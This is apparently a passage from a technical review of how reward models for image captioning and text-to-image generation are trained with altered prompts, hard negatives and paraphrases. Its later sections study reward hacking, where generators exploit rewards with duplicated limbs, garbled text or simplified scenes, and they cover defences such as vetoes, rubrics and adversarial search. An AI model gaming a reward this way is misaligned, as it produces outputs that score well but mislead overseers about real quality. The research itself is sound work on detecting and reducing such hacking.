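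Hsieh and colleagues checked the edited captions against their images by hand to remove false negatives. Even carefully built datasets contain some. People wrote Winoground's captions so that each would fit only one of two images, but *Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs* (2023) lists 46 of the 400 items as having a caption that fits both images or neither.

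Negation makes the problem worse because a statement about what is absent is true of many pictures. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, studied NegBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the image for a caption such as one about a clean, empty kitchen with nobody in it. Many kitchen photographs fit, but only one counts as correct. CLIP's top result was that image 24% of the time. Sammani and colleagues then used a vision-language model to check whether each top result fitted the description and whether the excluded object was present. By that standard, 40% of CLIP's top results were correct.

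The same two questions could screen training pairs, although a judge that miscounts would let wrong counts through. The screening should come before any filter for difficulty. Suppose 5% of altered prompts are still true, which makes them false negatives, and a filter keeps only the pairs on which the current reward model is wrong or unsure. If the filter keeps all the false negatives but only 20% of the valid pairs, the share of false negatives rises from 5% to 21%.

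### Clues in the wording

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, found that CLIP and similar models could still accurately match images to captions whose words had been shuffled, so the models had little reason to learn word order. To teach CLIP word order, the researchers created NegCLIP by adding captions with swapped words to its training. For example, a caption about a horse eating grass and a zebra drinking water might become one in which the zebra eats and the horse drinks.

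NegCLIP trains on batches of N images, each batch with N true captions and N swapped ones. The model has to match each image to its own caption out of all 2N. It also has to match each true caption to its image, but this step leaves out the swapped captions because they have no matching image. NegCLIP's accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on a test of relations and from 62% to 71% on a test of attributes, where chance is 50%. On two tests of word order, where chance is 20%, it rose from 46% to 86% and from 59% to 91%.

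The training data never includes an image for which a swapped caption is right. A model can therefore lower its loss by giving a low score to any caption that reads like "the grass is eating the horse", whatever the picture shows. In the earlier algebra, this changes h(x), the part of the score that depends only on the prompt.

Hsieh and colleagues showed how strong such clues were in the tests of the time. They had two text-only models, one that estimates whether a statement is plausible and one that checks grammar, each choose between captions without the image. These models beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP on 9 of 10 benchmark tasks.

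For SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write fluent, sensible false captions. To balance the remaining pairs, they subtracted the false caption's plausibility score from the true one's, did the same for grammar, and placed each pair on a grid according to the two gaps. They kept equal numbers of pairs from each cell and the cell with the opposite gaps. For example, if 30 pairs had gaps of about +0.4 on both scores and 10 had gaps of about −0.4, they kept 10 of each. After this balancing, both text-only models scored about 50%.

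Most of the benefit of training on edits disappeared on SugarCrepe. Fine-tuning CLIP with replaced words, rather than on ordinary captions alone, raised accuracy from 77% to 95% on a test that used the same editing rules, but only from 85% to 88% on SugarCrepe's replaced words. For swaps, accuracy rose from 69% to 94% under the same editing rules and from 71% to 76% on SugarCrepe. People scored over 98% on both parts of SugarCrepe. Hsieh and colleagues left out negation because words like "no" and "not" reveal the edit even when the sentence is fluent.

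SugarCrepe also contains clues that can reveal the false caption without the image. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, trained a captioning model and tested it without the images. It averaged 82.4% on SugarCrepe, compared with 72.9% for CLIP. Where the false caption adds an object or attribute, the captioning model scored 98% to 99%, and even a general language model scored over 90% by picking the caption with the higher total probability. That method favours short texts, and adding a detail makes a caption longer. ImageReward's 96% on added details is therefore weak evidence that it compared the prompt with the image.

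Balancing the data against particular models removed only the clues those models could detect. Udandarao and colleagues found that a model from the same family as SugarCrepe's grammar checker, but trained for a different task, scored 68.5%, and a larger text model scored 79.5%. They recommend taking true and false captions from the same source instead of relying on a filter.

Some edits leave fewer clues than others. On VALSE, another caption test, a language model without the image could tell the real caption from one that swapped who was doing what to whom 89% of the time, because the swapped version was often absurd. On two of the three counting tasks, the text-only models scored only between 45% and 53%. "Three dogs" is about as plausible as "two dogs", so changing a count is a relatively safe way to perturb a prompt.

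A policy can't directly exploit a wording clue, because the user's prompt is fixed and h(x) cancels when the reward model compares outputs for it. But the clue weakens the training signal that teaches the reward model to look at the output. If the wording alone gives the right prompt a probability of 99%, the signal from a training pair falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Dataset builders can measure the problem by training a model on only the prompt text from some of the pairs and testing it on the rest. Accuracy well above 50% means that the wording helps reveal which prompt is right.

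### Making each prompt true of one image

A more thorough remedy is to find a second image that matches the altered prompt. Suppose the prompts are "a black cat on a white sofa" and "a white cat on a black sofa", and the reward model scores the first prompt's wording higher by δ. Let b be +m when the prompt and image match and −m when they don't.

With the black cat's picture, the right prompt leads by 2m + δ. With the white cat's picture, the other prompt is right and leads by 2m − δ. The next table gives the average loss with one picture and with both.

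| What the reward model has learned | Black cat's picture only | Both pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (m = 0, δ = 0) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| A slight preference for one wording (m = 0, δ = 0.8) | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| A strong preference for one wording (m = 0, δ = 4) | 0.02 | 2.02 |
| The match between prompt and picture (m = 1, δ = 0) | 0.13 | 0.13 |

With one picture, a strong preference for the wording lowers the loss more than learning the match does. With both pictures, any such preference raises the loss, so the best δ is zero for every value of m. The bonus for an attractive picture still cancels in each comparison. Training could also compare the two pictures under each prompt, which would penalise a bias towards either picture in the same way.

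*Winoground* (2022) uses this arrangement as a test. Its group score counts an item as correct only if the model picks the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. A model that guesses would get one item in six right, according to *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022).

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score underestimates what models can do. They propose a more lenient condition, GroupMatch:

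r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) > r(x₁, y₂) + r(x₂, y₁).

This is the crossed comparison from the dog example, so only b affects the result. SigLIP-B16, a model similar to CLIP, scored 10% on Winoground by the group score and 67% by GroupMatch, though the score expected by chance also rises, from 17% to 50%. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, went from 70% to 91%. People score an estimated 85.5%, but that is a group score, so comparing it with GPT-4.1's 91% by GroupMatch favours GPT-4.1.

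GroupMatch is a good test of whether a model has any information about the match, but it is a poor guide to how well the model would work as a reward, because the bonus for looks still counts when the model compares images for one prompt. With m = 0.4, the reward model in the dog example would pass GroupMatch and still choose the wrong picture.

The main difficulty with symmetric data is getting the second image. Photographs that differ only in the required way are hard to find, and an image generator may draw the altered prompt incorrectly. ColorSwap, the only source in the CrossPairs mixture that guarantees this symmetry, supplies about 1% of the examples. An easier but weaker measure is to make each edit as common as its reverse across the whole dataset.

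### Whether one kind of edit helps with another

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, give a theoretical reason why training a model to match images to captions may not teach it details. Under certain assumptions about how images and captions arise, they prove that some text encoders reach the best possible value of CLIP's training objective but cannot tell a caption from a version with swapped, replaced or added words. They do not prove that training finds such encoders. The proof concerns training without deliberate edits, but a similar worry applies to training with them. If no example contains a particular error, the loss may not determine how the model responds to it.

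A model may already contain the information needed to detect an error. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested CLIP on simple scenes with objects such as a red cube and a blue sphere. CLIP picked the right caption over one with the colours swapped only 56% of the time. Yet a linear classifier could identify a given object's colour 96% of the time from CLIP's representation of the image alone, and 100% of the time from its representation of the caption. Guessing among the eight colours would be right about 12% of the time. The test scenes contained combinations of colour and object that were not in the classifiers' training data.

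CLIP encoded which colour belonged to which object, but its similarity score made little use of that information. Training a single linear transformation of the caption representations with swapped captions improved the matching on several datasets. If training on edits mainly teaches a model to use features it already has, a few examples may be enough, but learning to use the features for colour might not help with counts.

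Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned versions of CLIP on the same images with different kinds of edit and tested each version on all three parts of SugarCrepe, which allows a rough test of transfer. The figures are percentages.

| Edits in training | Replaced words | Swapped words | Added details |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 70.8 | 85.6 |
| Replaced words | 88.3 | 74.9 | 90.2 |
| Swapped words | 85.5 | 76.2 | 86.6 |
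| Negation | 85.0 | 70.3 | 85.8 |

Training on replaced words helped with every kind of error, while training on swaps helped mainly with swaps. Training on negation didn't help with any kind of error here, although the same model scored 99.5% at spotting negated captions. The clues that remain in SugarCrepe make even the positive results uncertain, especially those for added details.

Sammani and colleagues compared three fine-tuned versions of CLIP on two tests made up of requests that exclude something. NegBench uses detailed captions, while their own test, SimpleNeg, uses short requests, such as one for a supermarket with a shopping cart but no cashier. The table gives the percentage of top results that matched the description and did not contain the excluded object.

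| Model | Main training edits | NegBench | SimpleNeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| NegCLIP | Varied | 53.1 | 46.0 |
| CLIP-CC12M | Mostly negation | 43.8 | 53.1 |
| ConCLIP | Negation | 41.6 | 30.7 |

NegCLIP did best on the detailed captions, which Sammani and colleagues attribute to its more varied training data. The model trained mostly on negation did best on the short requests, where the word "no" matters more. The two tests would therefore lead to different conclusions about which training data to use.

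ConCLIP is an extreme case of a model that learned to recognise an edit instead of its meaning. It gives all negated captions nearly the same representation, whatever object they exclude, and retrieves unrelated images. It still appeared slightly better than CLIP on NegBench's standard measure.

### Rewordings that should not change the score

A reward model should respond to an edit that makes a prompt false and ignore one that only rephrases it. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, use "hard positive" for a slightly changed caption that is still true. For a picture of brown grass, "blue grass" is a hard negative and "chestnut grass" is a hard positive. One version of CLIP, fine-tuned on hard negatives, scored the original caption 0.152, "blue grass" 0.143 and "chestnut grass" 0.134, so it ranked the correct rewording below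 the false one.

If every changed caption in the training data is false, a model can succeed by detecting that a caption has changed, without learning which changes affect the meaning.

Kamath and colleagues built a test with 56,191 images, each with an original caption, a false edit and a harmless rewording. Ordinary accuracy is how often the original scores higher than the false edit. The stricter measure requires both the original and the rewording to score higher than the false edit, which guessing would achieve 33% of the time. Brittleness is how often the false edit scores between the original and the rewording. These are the percentages for captions with one word or phrase replaced.

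| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Both true captions higher | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| SVLC (false edits) | 76.6 | 44.5 | 39.9 |
| DAC-LLM (false edits and machine-written captions) | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 |
| Kamath and colleagues, false edits only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 |
| Kamath and colleagues, with hard positives | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 |
| People | 97 | 97 | 0 |

DAC-LLM gained 26 points over CLIP on ordinary accuracy but only 2 on the stricter measure. But not every model trained on false edits became more brittle. Kamath and colleagues' own version was slightly less brittle than CLIP on replaced words, though more brittle on swaps.

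To fix this, they added a hard positive, written by a Llama 2 model, for each of 591,753 training captions. This improved the stricter measure by 2.3 points for replaced words but only 0.6 for swaps, and it lowered ordinary accuracy. A model trained on hard positives with no false edits tended to ignore changes altogether, so the balance between the two kinds of example also matters.

Freer paraphrases are not an adequate substitute. Adding them to SVLC's training reduced its brittleness from 39.9% to 29.8% for replaced words but increased it from 20.8% to 22.8% for swaps. The stricter score for swaps also fell by 16 points. Kamath and colleagues conclude that such paraphrases make models more oversensitive, but their figures support this only for swaps.

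Hard positives can also weaken the wording shortcut. Suppose a false edit is compared with the original caption half the time and with a harmless rewording the other half. A model that only detects changes gets every comparison with an original right but only half of those with a rewording, so its accuracy can't exceed 75%. Hard positives help in this way only if harmless and harmful edits read alike. In Kamath and colleagues' training data, the two kinds came from different procedures, so a model might still have told them apart by style. Using one language model to write both could reduce that risk.

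Rewording a prompt does no harm if it lowers all the outputs' scores equally, because their ranking stays the same. It does harm if it reduces b(x, y), because the ranking then depends more on looks or length. The general-purpose text reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested were fairly stable when only the prompt was reworded, but those models had not been trained on near copies of the prompt.

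### Rewording and editing the response

Changes to the response are more dangerous, because a policy can make them itself. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 changes to items from RewardBench. Most were meant to preserve the meaning, and all were meant not to change which response was better. They included paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and changes to code formatting.

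Accuracy fell for reward models of every type and size tested, sometimes below chance. In RewardBench's math items, the correct solution always has its answer in a box and the incorrect one has it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The scalar reward model that originally scored best lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response y and its paraphrase y′ similar scores. Given a human rating s, the loss for each example is

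loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))².

They set α to 10. A model could satisfy the second term alone by giving every response the same score, so the sensitivity has to come from the human ratings.

| Part of the test | Training | Original items | Changed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% |
| Chat Hard | With paraphrase term | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% |
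| Reasoning | With paraphrase term | 84.9% | 69.1% |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% |
| Safety | With paraphrase term | 78.9% | 73.1% |

On Chat Hard and reasoning, the new model did worse on the original items but better on the changed ones. On safety, it did worse on both. Surprisingly, the gains were mostly on types of changes that were not in the training. On Chat Hard, the accuracy drop from paraphrasing shrank only from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the drop from other changes shrank from 17.1 to 8.9.

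In best-of-64 selection and in fine-tuning on the selected responses, the new reward model's results won up to 59% of comparisons with the standard one's. The judge was the same kind of Llama model that had written the paraphrases. Wu and colleagues also tried paraphrasing the prompts instead of the responses, but this worked less well in early experiments.

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), combines both kinds of example. It uses a language model to identify which qualities matter for a given question, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites a response to improve or damage one of those qualities, and the reward model becomes sensitive to that quality by learning to prefer the better version.

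To teach invariance, they put two responses under an unrelated question and label them a tie. If Δ is the gap between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ · [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ],

which is lowest when Δ is zero. As with RRM's ties, a reward model can satisfy this loss and still favour the longer of two relevant responses. Crome's rewritten responses address this more directly, because both versions answer the question and differ mainly in one quality.

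With Gemma-2-9B judging pairs of responses, Crome averaged 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for standard training. The largest gains over RRM were in safety and reasoning. On Chat Hard, Crome beat standard training in all six setups tested but beat RRM in only three. It was also more robust than RRM to 21 of 23 changes from reWordBench, which Srivastava and colleagues reconstructed because it was not yet public.

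In their ablation, adding ties to the improved and damaged responses raised accuracy on both RewardBench and reWordBench, whichever kind of tie was used. Ties under unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties paired the preferred response with the rejected one rewritten to have the preferred response's content but keep its own style.

Another approach is to reduce the influence of preference pairs that seem to depend on style. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use simple rules to remove formatting, wordiness or stock phrases from the preferred response. They then measure how much its lead over the rejected response changes. If s is the average change plus a penalty for each time the preference reverses, the pair's weight in training is

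weight = max(0.1, 1 − s).

If the preferred response leads by 1.2 points with its formatting and 0.7 without it, s is 0.5 and the pair counts half as much as usual. Because s is in units of reward, a model that gives larger gaps overall will also tend to produce larger values of s, so some pairs may lose weight for reasons unrelated to style.

DynaCF was most useful on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models can see past superficial features. It raised accuracy there from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. When Liu, Miao and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, the smaller model's overall score fell from 69.0% to 66.4%, whereas recalculating them throughout training raised it to 73.1%. A pair that is harmless at the start can become a source of shortcuts once the reward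 model has learned to rely on the feature in question.

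## What happens when a policy optimises the reward

A reward model's accuracy on a test set measures how well it judges outputs from people or other models. When a policy is trained against the reward, the policy produces the outputs, and training favours the highest-scoring ones, including any that score highly by mistake. Training the reward model on altered prompts could therefore improve its results on every test so far and leave the reward just as easy to exploit.

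### What would show less hacking

A direct test would be to train two reward models that differ only in whether their data include altered prompts, then optimise the same generator against each, recording the reward model's score and an independent measure of quality, such as human ratings, throughout. If altered prompts reduce hacking, the score and the independent measure should diverge less with the reward model trained on them. The independent measure must not be used to train the reward model, tune its settings or decide when to stop.

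A better result at one level of optimisation isn't enough. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-N selection gives quality as d(p − qd), where d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from the generator's usual ones. The table gives three invented cases.

| Reward model | p | q | Peak quality | d at the peak | Samples needed to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.0 | about 150 |
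| More useful | 1.2 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 2.0 | about 150 |
| Harder to exploit | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 2.5 | about 1,400 |

The "more useful" reward gives better outputs than the ordinary one at every N until both have lost all their gains, but quality starts to fall at the same N with both. Only the last reward can be optimised further before quality falls. Telling the rewards apart requires the whole curve of quality against N, which neither the CrossPairs experiments nor Kim and colleagues' tests measured.

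Accuracy on fixed pairs can't replace these curves, because a rare error hardly affects it. Suppose a reward model orders outputs perfectly, except that one output in a thousand has a flaw that gets the top score. A random test pair includes such an output 0.2% of the time, so accuracy is at least 99.8%. But best-of-N selection picks a flawed output 1.6% of the time with 16 samples, 23% with 256 and 63% with 1,000. Reinforcement learning can also make the flaw common.

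The negative sampler is unlikely to have covered that flaw. Changing "two dogs" to "three dogs" in an instruction teaches a reward model about the outputs in its training data, which may not include two dogs with five legs each. RRM's planted phrase tested resistance to a flaw the researchers had chosen in advance, not to the kind a policy finds on its own.

### Choosing among a generator's own captions

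Li and colleagues tested whether their heads, small scoring layers trained on edited captions, could pick good outputs from a real generator. Two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, each produced 16 candidates per prompt. The researchers measured caption quality with CHAIR, which detects objects that a caption mentions but the image doesn't contain. The figures below are averages over both generators and two sets of 500 captioning prompts.

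| Choice of caption | Captions that mention an absent object |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding (the likeliest word at each step) | 37.1% |
| Random choice from the 16 | 39.0% |
| 8-billion-parameter model's head, trained on edited captions | 39.6% |
| Head retrained on the generators' own errors | 32.0% |
| Best choice according to CHAIR | 7.6% |

Li and colleagues say the heads trained on edits performed at the level of greedy decoding. The head shown in the table did no better than picking a caption at random, although most pools contained a caption with no such error.

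The heads had still learned to recognise errors. When Li and colleagues added copies of the candidates with one deliberate mistake in each, every scorer ranked the original above its copy at least 93% of the time. But the original led by only 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the scores within a pool. Ordinary differences between captions could easily outweigh one error, much as good looks outweighed the wrong number of dogs when m was 0.4.

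The heads had not simply learned to reject edited text either. When an edit kept the caption true, the smaller model's head scored the original higher 51% of the time, and the larger model's head did so 29% of the time. Choosing the more probable text picked the original 91% of the time.

Benchmark accuracy also poorly predicted how well a reward model selected answers. Li and colleagues tested this on 500 hard questions that Claude had written about photographs. With the 8-billion-parameter generator, taking the most common of the 16 answers gave 66.8% accuracy. The smaller model's head reached 77.6%, and an untrained judge, which picks the answer to which the smaller model assigns the highest probability, reached 76.0%, although on VL-RewardBench the head scores about 68% and the judge 57%. The smaller model's head also beat the larger model's by 3.6 points, although the larger model's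 head scores higher on the benchmarks.

Whether any of these scorers helped depended mostly on the generator. In this test the larger generator was often confidently wrong, so its most common answer was unreliable. On two other question sets, MathVista and MMMU, choosing the most common answer scored 1.4 to 3.8 points higher than using the head's choice.

### Retraining on the policy's errors

Li and colleagues then kept the scoring layer and the loss but changed the training pairs. Each of the 3,462 new pairs contained a correct and an incorrect output from the same generator for the same prompt. They used CHAIR to label the captions and reference answers to label the responses to questions.

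The retrained head reduced the share of captions with absent objects by 5.1 points compared with greedy decoding. Some of its training pairs came from the same pools of candidates as the test, which could inflate that figure. When Li and colleagues left every pair from one set of captioning prompts out of training and tested the head on that set, the reduction was 4.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 6.9.

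Meanwhile, accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%, and on its hallucination questions from 76.9% to 68.8%. Although the head had become better at avoiding hallucinations in these generators' captions, it was worse at recognising them in other models' responses. About 70% of the new pairs concerned questions rather than captions, which may explain part of the drop. The conflict may be avoidable, since further training of an existing head on verified pairs with the 4-billion-parameter model left its VL-RewardBench score slightly higher, at 69.0% instead of 68.0%.

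The main weakness of this experiment is that it used CHAIR both to label the captions and to measure the improvement. CHAIR checks a fixed list of objects, so a head can improve the result by choosing captions that mention fewer of those objects. Li and colleagues accept that they have shown fewer mentions of absent objects, not greater accuracy overall. They suggest POPE, another test of object hallucination, as an independent check.

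In a repeat of the procedure for image generation, Qwen-Image drew 12 images for each of 160 difficult prompts, and an object detector checked objects, counts, colours and positions. A randomly chosen image passed 76.5% of the time, and at least one of the 12 images passed for 95.6% of prompts. Gains are relative to choosing at random.

| Selector | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|
| 2-billion-parameter model's head, trained on edited captions | −6.5 points |
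| Heads trained on images from edited prompts | +2.5 points |
| CLIP | +3.0 points |
| 8-billion-parameter model's head, trained on the generator's verified errors | +5.4 points |

The confidence interval for the last gain runs from 0.5 to 10.3 points, so its lead over CLIP is uncertain. The detector again supplied both the labels and the final score.

Neither kind of head clearly helped to train a generator. One round of direct preference optimisation on pairs chosen by the 8-billion-parameter model's head lowered the share of captions with absent objects from 44.6% to 39.0%, but random pairs lowered it to 41.2%, and the head's pairs also made the captions 7% shorter. As a share of all objects mentioned, absent objects fell from 8.3% to 7.9% with the head's pairs and to 8.2% with random ones. For Qwen-Image, none of seven fine-tuning variants clearly changed the pass rate.

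Choosing one of 16 candidates is also fairly mild optimisation. Li and colleagues' results show that a reward can fail to help before hacking begins, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a policy optimises the reward much more strongly.

### Rewards for matching the prompt

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* describes longer runs, up to about 3,000 steps, with the image generator Janus-Pro. One reward was the preference model HPS. Two others measured how well the image matched the prompt: Grounding DINO, an object detector, and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge the match. The researchers tracked each reward alongside several measures that the run was not optimising.

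Rewards for matching the prompt could be exploited too. Training with Grounding DINO or ORM raised the score on the reward being used but lowered measures of human preference and image quality. Training with HPS made images look better but match the prompt less well. HPS also led to saturated colours, while the matching rewards led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Every reward, including HPS combined with Grounding DINO, led to distorted objects, duplicated limbs or merged figures, such as a human body with a bear's head.

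None of these flaws necessarily contradicts the prompt. A detector that finds a tennis racket may give a bent one the full score. A separate test used 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one with visible artifacts and one without. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149. When the scores differed, both usually favoured the clean image (46 pairs to 13 for Grounding DINO and 39 to 14 for ORM). Because these rewards missed the flaws in most pairs, they did little to steer the generator away from them.

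The researchers therefore added ArtifactReward, the separate reward for images without unrealistic artifacts, which chose the clean image in 80% of the pairs. The next table shows GPT-4o's ratings, from 0 to 1, of the trained generators on the WISE benchmark. "Match" is consistency with the prompt.

| Training reward | Match, 1B | Realism, 1B | Match, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
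| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.426 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.447 | 0.630 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.560 | 0.467 | 0.636 |

ArtifactReward improved both ratings in every case, especially realism. Without it, every reward still improved both ratings with the 1-billion-parameter generator. With the larger generator, HPS lowered both ratings and Grounding DINO lowered realism, while ORM improved both. Visible flaws from reward hacking therefore don't always mean that the images have become worse overall. The study did not compare versions of a reward trained with and without altered prompts, so it doesn't show how much such training would help.

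### Adding questions and vetoes

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) give a fuller example of divergence in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They trained a preference reward model on about 5 million human votes and used it to optimise FLUX.2-dev, a recent image generator. The reward kept rising, but overall quality soon levelled off and then fell. On following the prompt, the trained generator beat the original in less than half of comparisons, and it did worse as training continued. Optimising for PickScore had a similar effect.

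A reward for following the prompt was not enough either. Ban and colleagues broke each prompt into an average of 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a requested object was present, and used the share of questions that a vision-language model answered "yes" as the reward. After training on this reward alone, the generator's images lost detail and some requested styles. The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the trained generator's images above the original generator's, with each of the two preference models.

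| Training reward | Ban and colleagues' preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Questions only | 36.6% | – |
| Preference and questions | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| The same, with a penalty for unrequested additions | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| The same, with vetoes for known hacks | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| The same, with a bonus for avoiding hacks instead of vetoes | 52.6% | 41.9% |
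| Average of the generators trained with and without vetoes | 66.0% | 62.6% |

The penalty for additions applied only to prompts that left little room for invention. Ban and colleagues designed the vetoes after inspecting 205 failures of the best generator trained without them. They found two recurring hacks, garbled text that nobody had requested and a drift towards photographic realism in prompts for other styles. If z is the normalised preference score, the veto changes it to

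z if no hack is detected, and min(z, 0) if one is.

Garbled text caps an image's score at 0, so an image that scored 1.2 gets 0, while one that scored −0.5 keeps its score. Images without garbled text get no bonus. A bonus would give the policy a new target that it could pursue at the expense of everything else, which may explain why the bonus worked so much worse.

The vetoes did not raise the overall win rate. The improvement came from averaging the weights of the two generators, which failed on different prompts. The vetoes may still have reduced the hacks, since clean text accounted for 9% of the wins with vetoes and 3% without. Counts of garbled text and unwanted realism before and after would be better evidence.

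Ban and colleagues also tested the generators in blind comparisons by users of Arena, a public leaderboard. The original FLUX.2-dev scored 1,133 points, the version without vetoes 1,190 and the averaged version 1,202. The uncertainty is about 13 points, so both versions clearly improved on the original, but the 12-point difference between them is not clear. The votes are good independent evidence about the finished generators, but they don't show how much longer each reward could have withstood optimisation, because the researchers chose each generator from five checkpoints by its win rate.

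### Learning which questions to ask

Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, replaced the single preference score with a list of explicit rules. A vision-language model looked at 256 pairs of images with human preferences and wrote possible reasons for each choice. The method then fitted weights that best predicted the preferences, kept up to 20 rules with positive weights, and wrote new rules for pairs that the current list got wrong. The final reward is

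reward = Σⱼ wⱼ · probability that the image satisfies rule j,

where another vision-language model supplies the probabilities and wⱼ is the rule's weight.

With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the rules scored 62.5% on the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3. On HPSv3's own test data, HPSv3 scored 74.0% and the rules 63.9%. Kao and colleagues then used the rules and HPSv3 as rewards for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and tested the results on two prompt-following benchmarks, each with short and long prompts. AutoRule is an earlier method that gives all its rules the same weight.

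| Reward | TIIF, short | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRule | 69.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

Training with HPSv3 improved results on one benchmark but worsened them on the other, so testing on only one could have hidden the problem. In one example, the prompt described a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 steps with HPSv3, the generator added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. AutoRule already achieved most of the improvement over HPSv3 in three of the four columns, so using explicit rules seems to matter more than how they are chosen and weighted.

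When 30 people chose among images from four generators for 20 prompts, they also favoured AutoRubric-T2I's, picking its image 44.8% of the time, where chance is 25%. But the researchers didn't collect human ratings throughout training, so a later decline remains possible. The method needs 20 calls to the judge for every image, or 800,000 calls for 10,000 prompts with four images each.

### Finding failures before the policy does

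Another approach is to search for a reward model's errors in advance. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that uses the reward model itself to guide the search.

To find good responses with low scores, REFORM uses a language model trained to write preferred responses. At each step, it picks one of the most likely next tokens that lowers the reward while keeping the text fluent. To find bad responses with high scores, it uses a model trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the reward. It runs both searches on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, keeps the new responses that the reward model ranks wrongly, and adds them to the training data with the correct labels.

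This search does roughly what a policy does when it exploits a reward, so it can find errors that fixed editing rules would miss. It needs little extra data. REFORM increased one dataset from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs, while RRM's method increased it to 340,296. The labels are less certain, because a response steered towards a low score may actually be worse.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the new reward models on responses with added padding, capital letters, repetition or misspelled harmful words. On average, accuracy fell less than it did for ordinary reward models or RRM, with a slight exception for capital letters. Accuracy on unchanged pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, but both drops are within sampling error for 512 test pairs. In best-of-16 selection and two kinds of policy training, the resulting text was as fluent as before and slightly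 less harmful, according to Gemini. They compared finished policies and did not measure how quality changed as optimisation increased.

REFORM changes responses rather than prompts, and its tests concern safety more than detail, but the same idea could work for altered prompts. One could have an image generator draw "three green dogs" and search for versions that the reward model scores highly against the prompt "two green dogs". These images would be hard negatives that target the reward model's current weaknesses.

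### Editing the scoring layer

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found that five high-quality reward models still had known problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and biases related to the order of answers.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, try to remove such biases without retraining. Their method edits w, the weights that the scoring layer gives to the model's features. For each type of hack, they take pairs that the model ranks wrongly and average the difference between the hacked response's features and the good one's. These averages define the directions to remove:

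new w = w − α · (the part of w that lies along those directions).

With α = 1, features along those directions no longer affect the score. The researchers chose values from 1.1 to 2.5, which reverse the effect. If a feature previously added 0.8 points, α = 1.25 makes it subtract 0.2.

Their benchmark, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a hacked one, covering 13 types of hack. In the professional pairs, the hacked response is almost the same length as the good one but contains a flaw such as a false authority or a missing caveat. Before editing, eight reward models chose the good response between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time.

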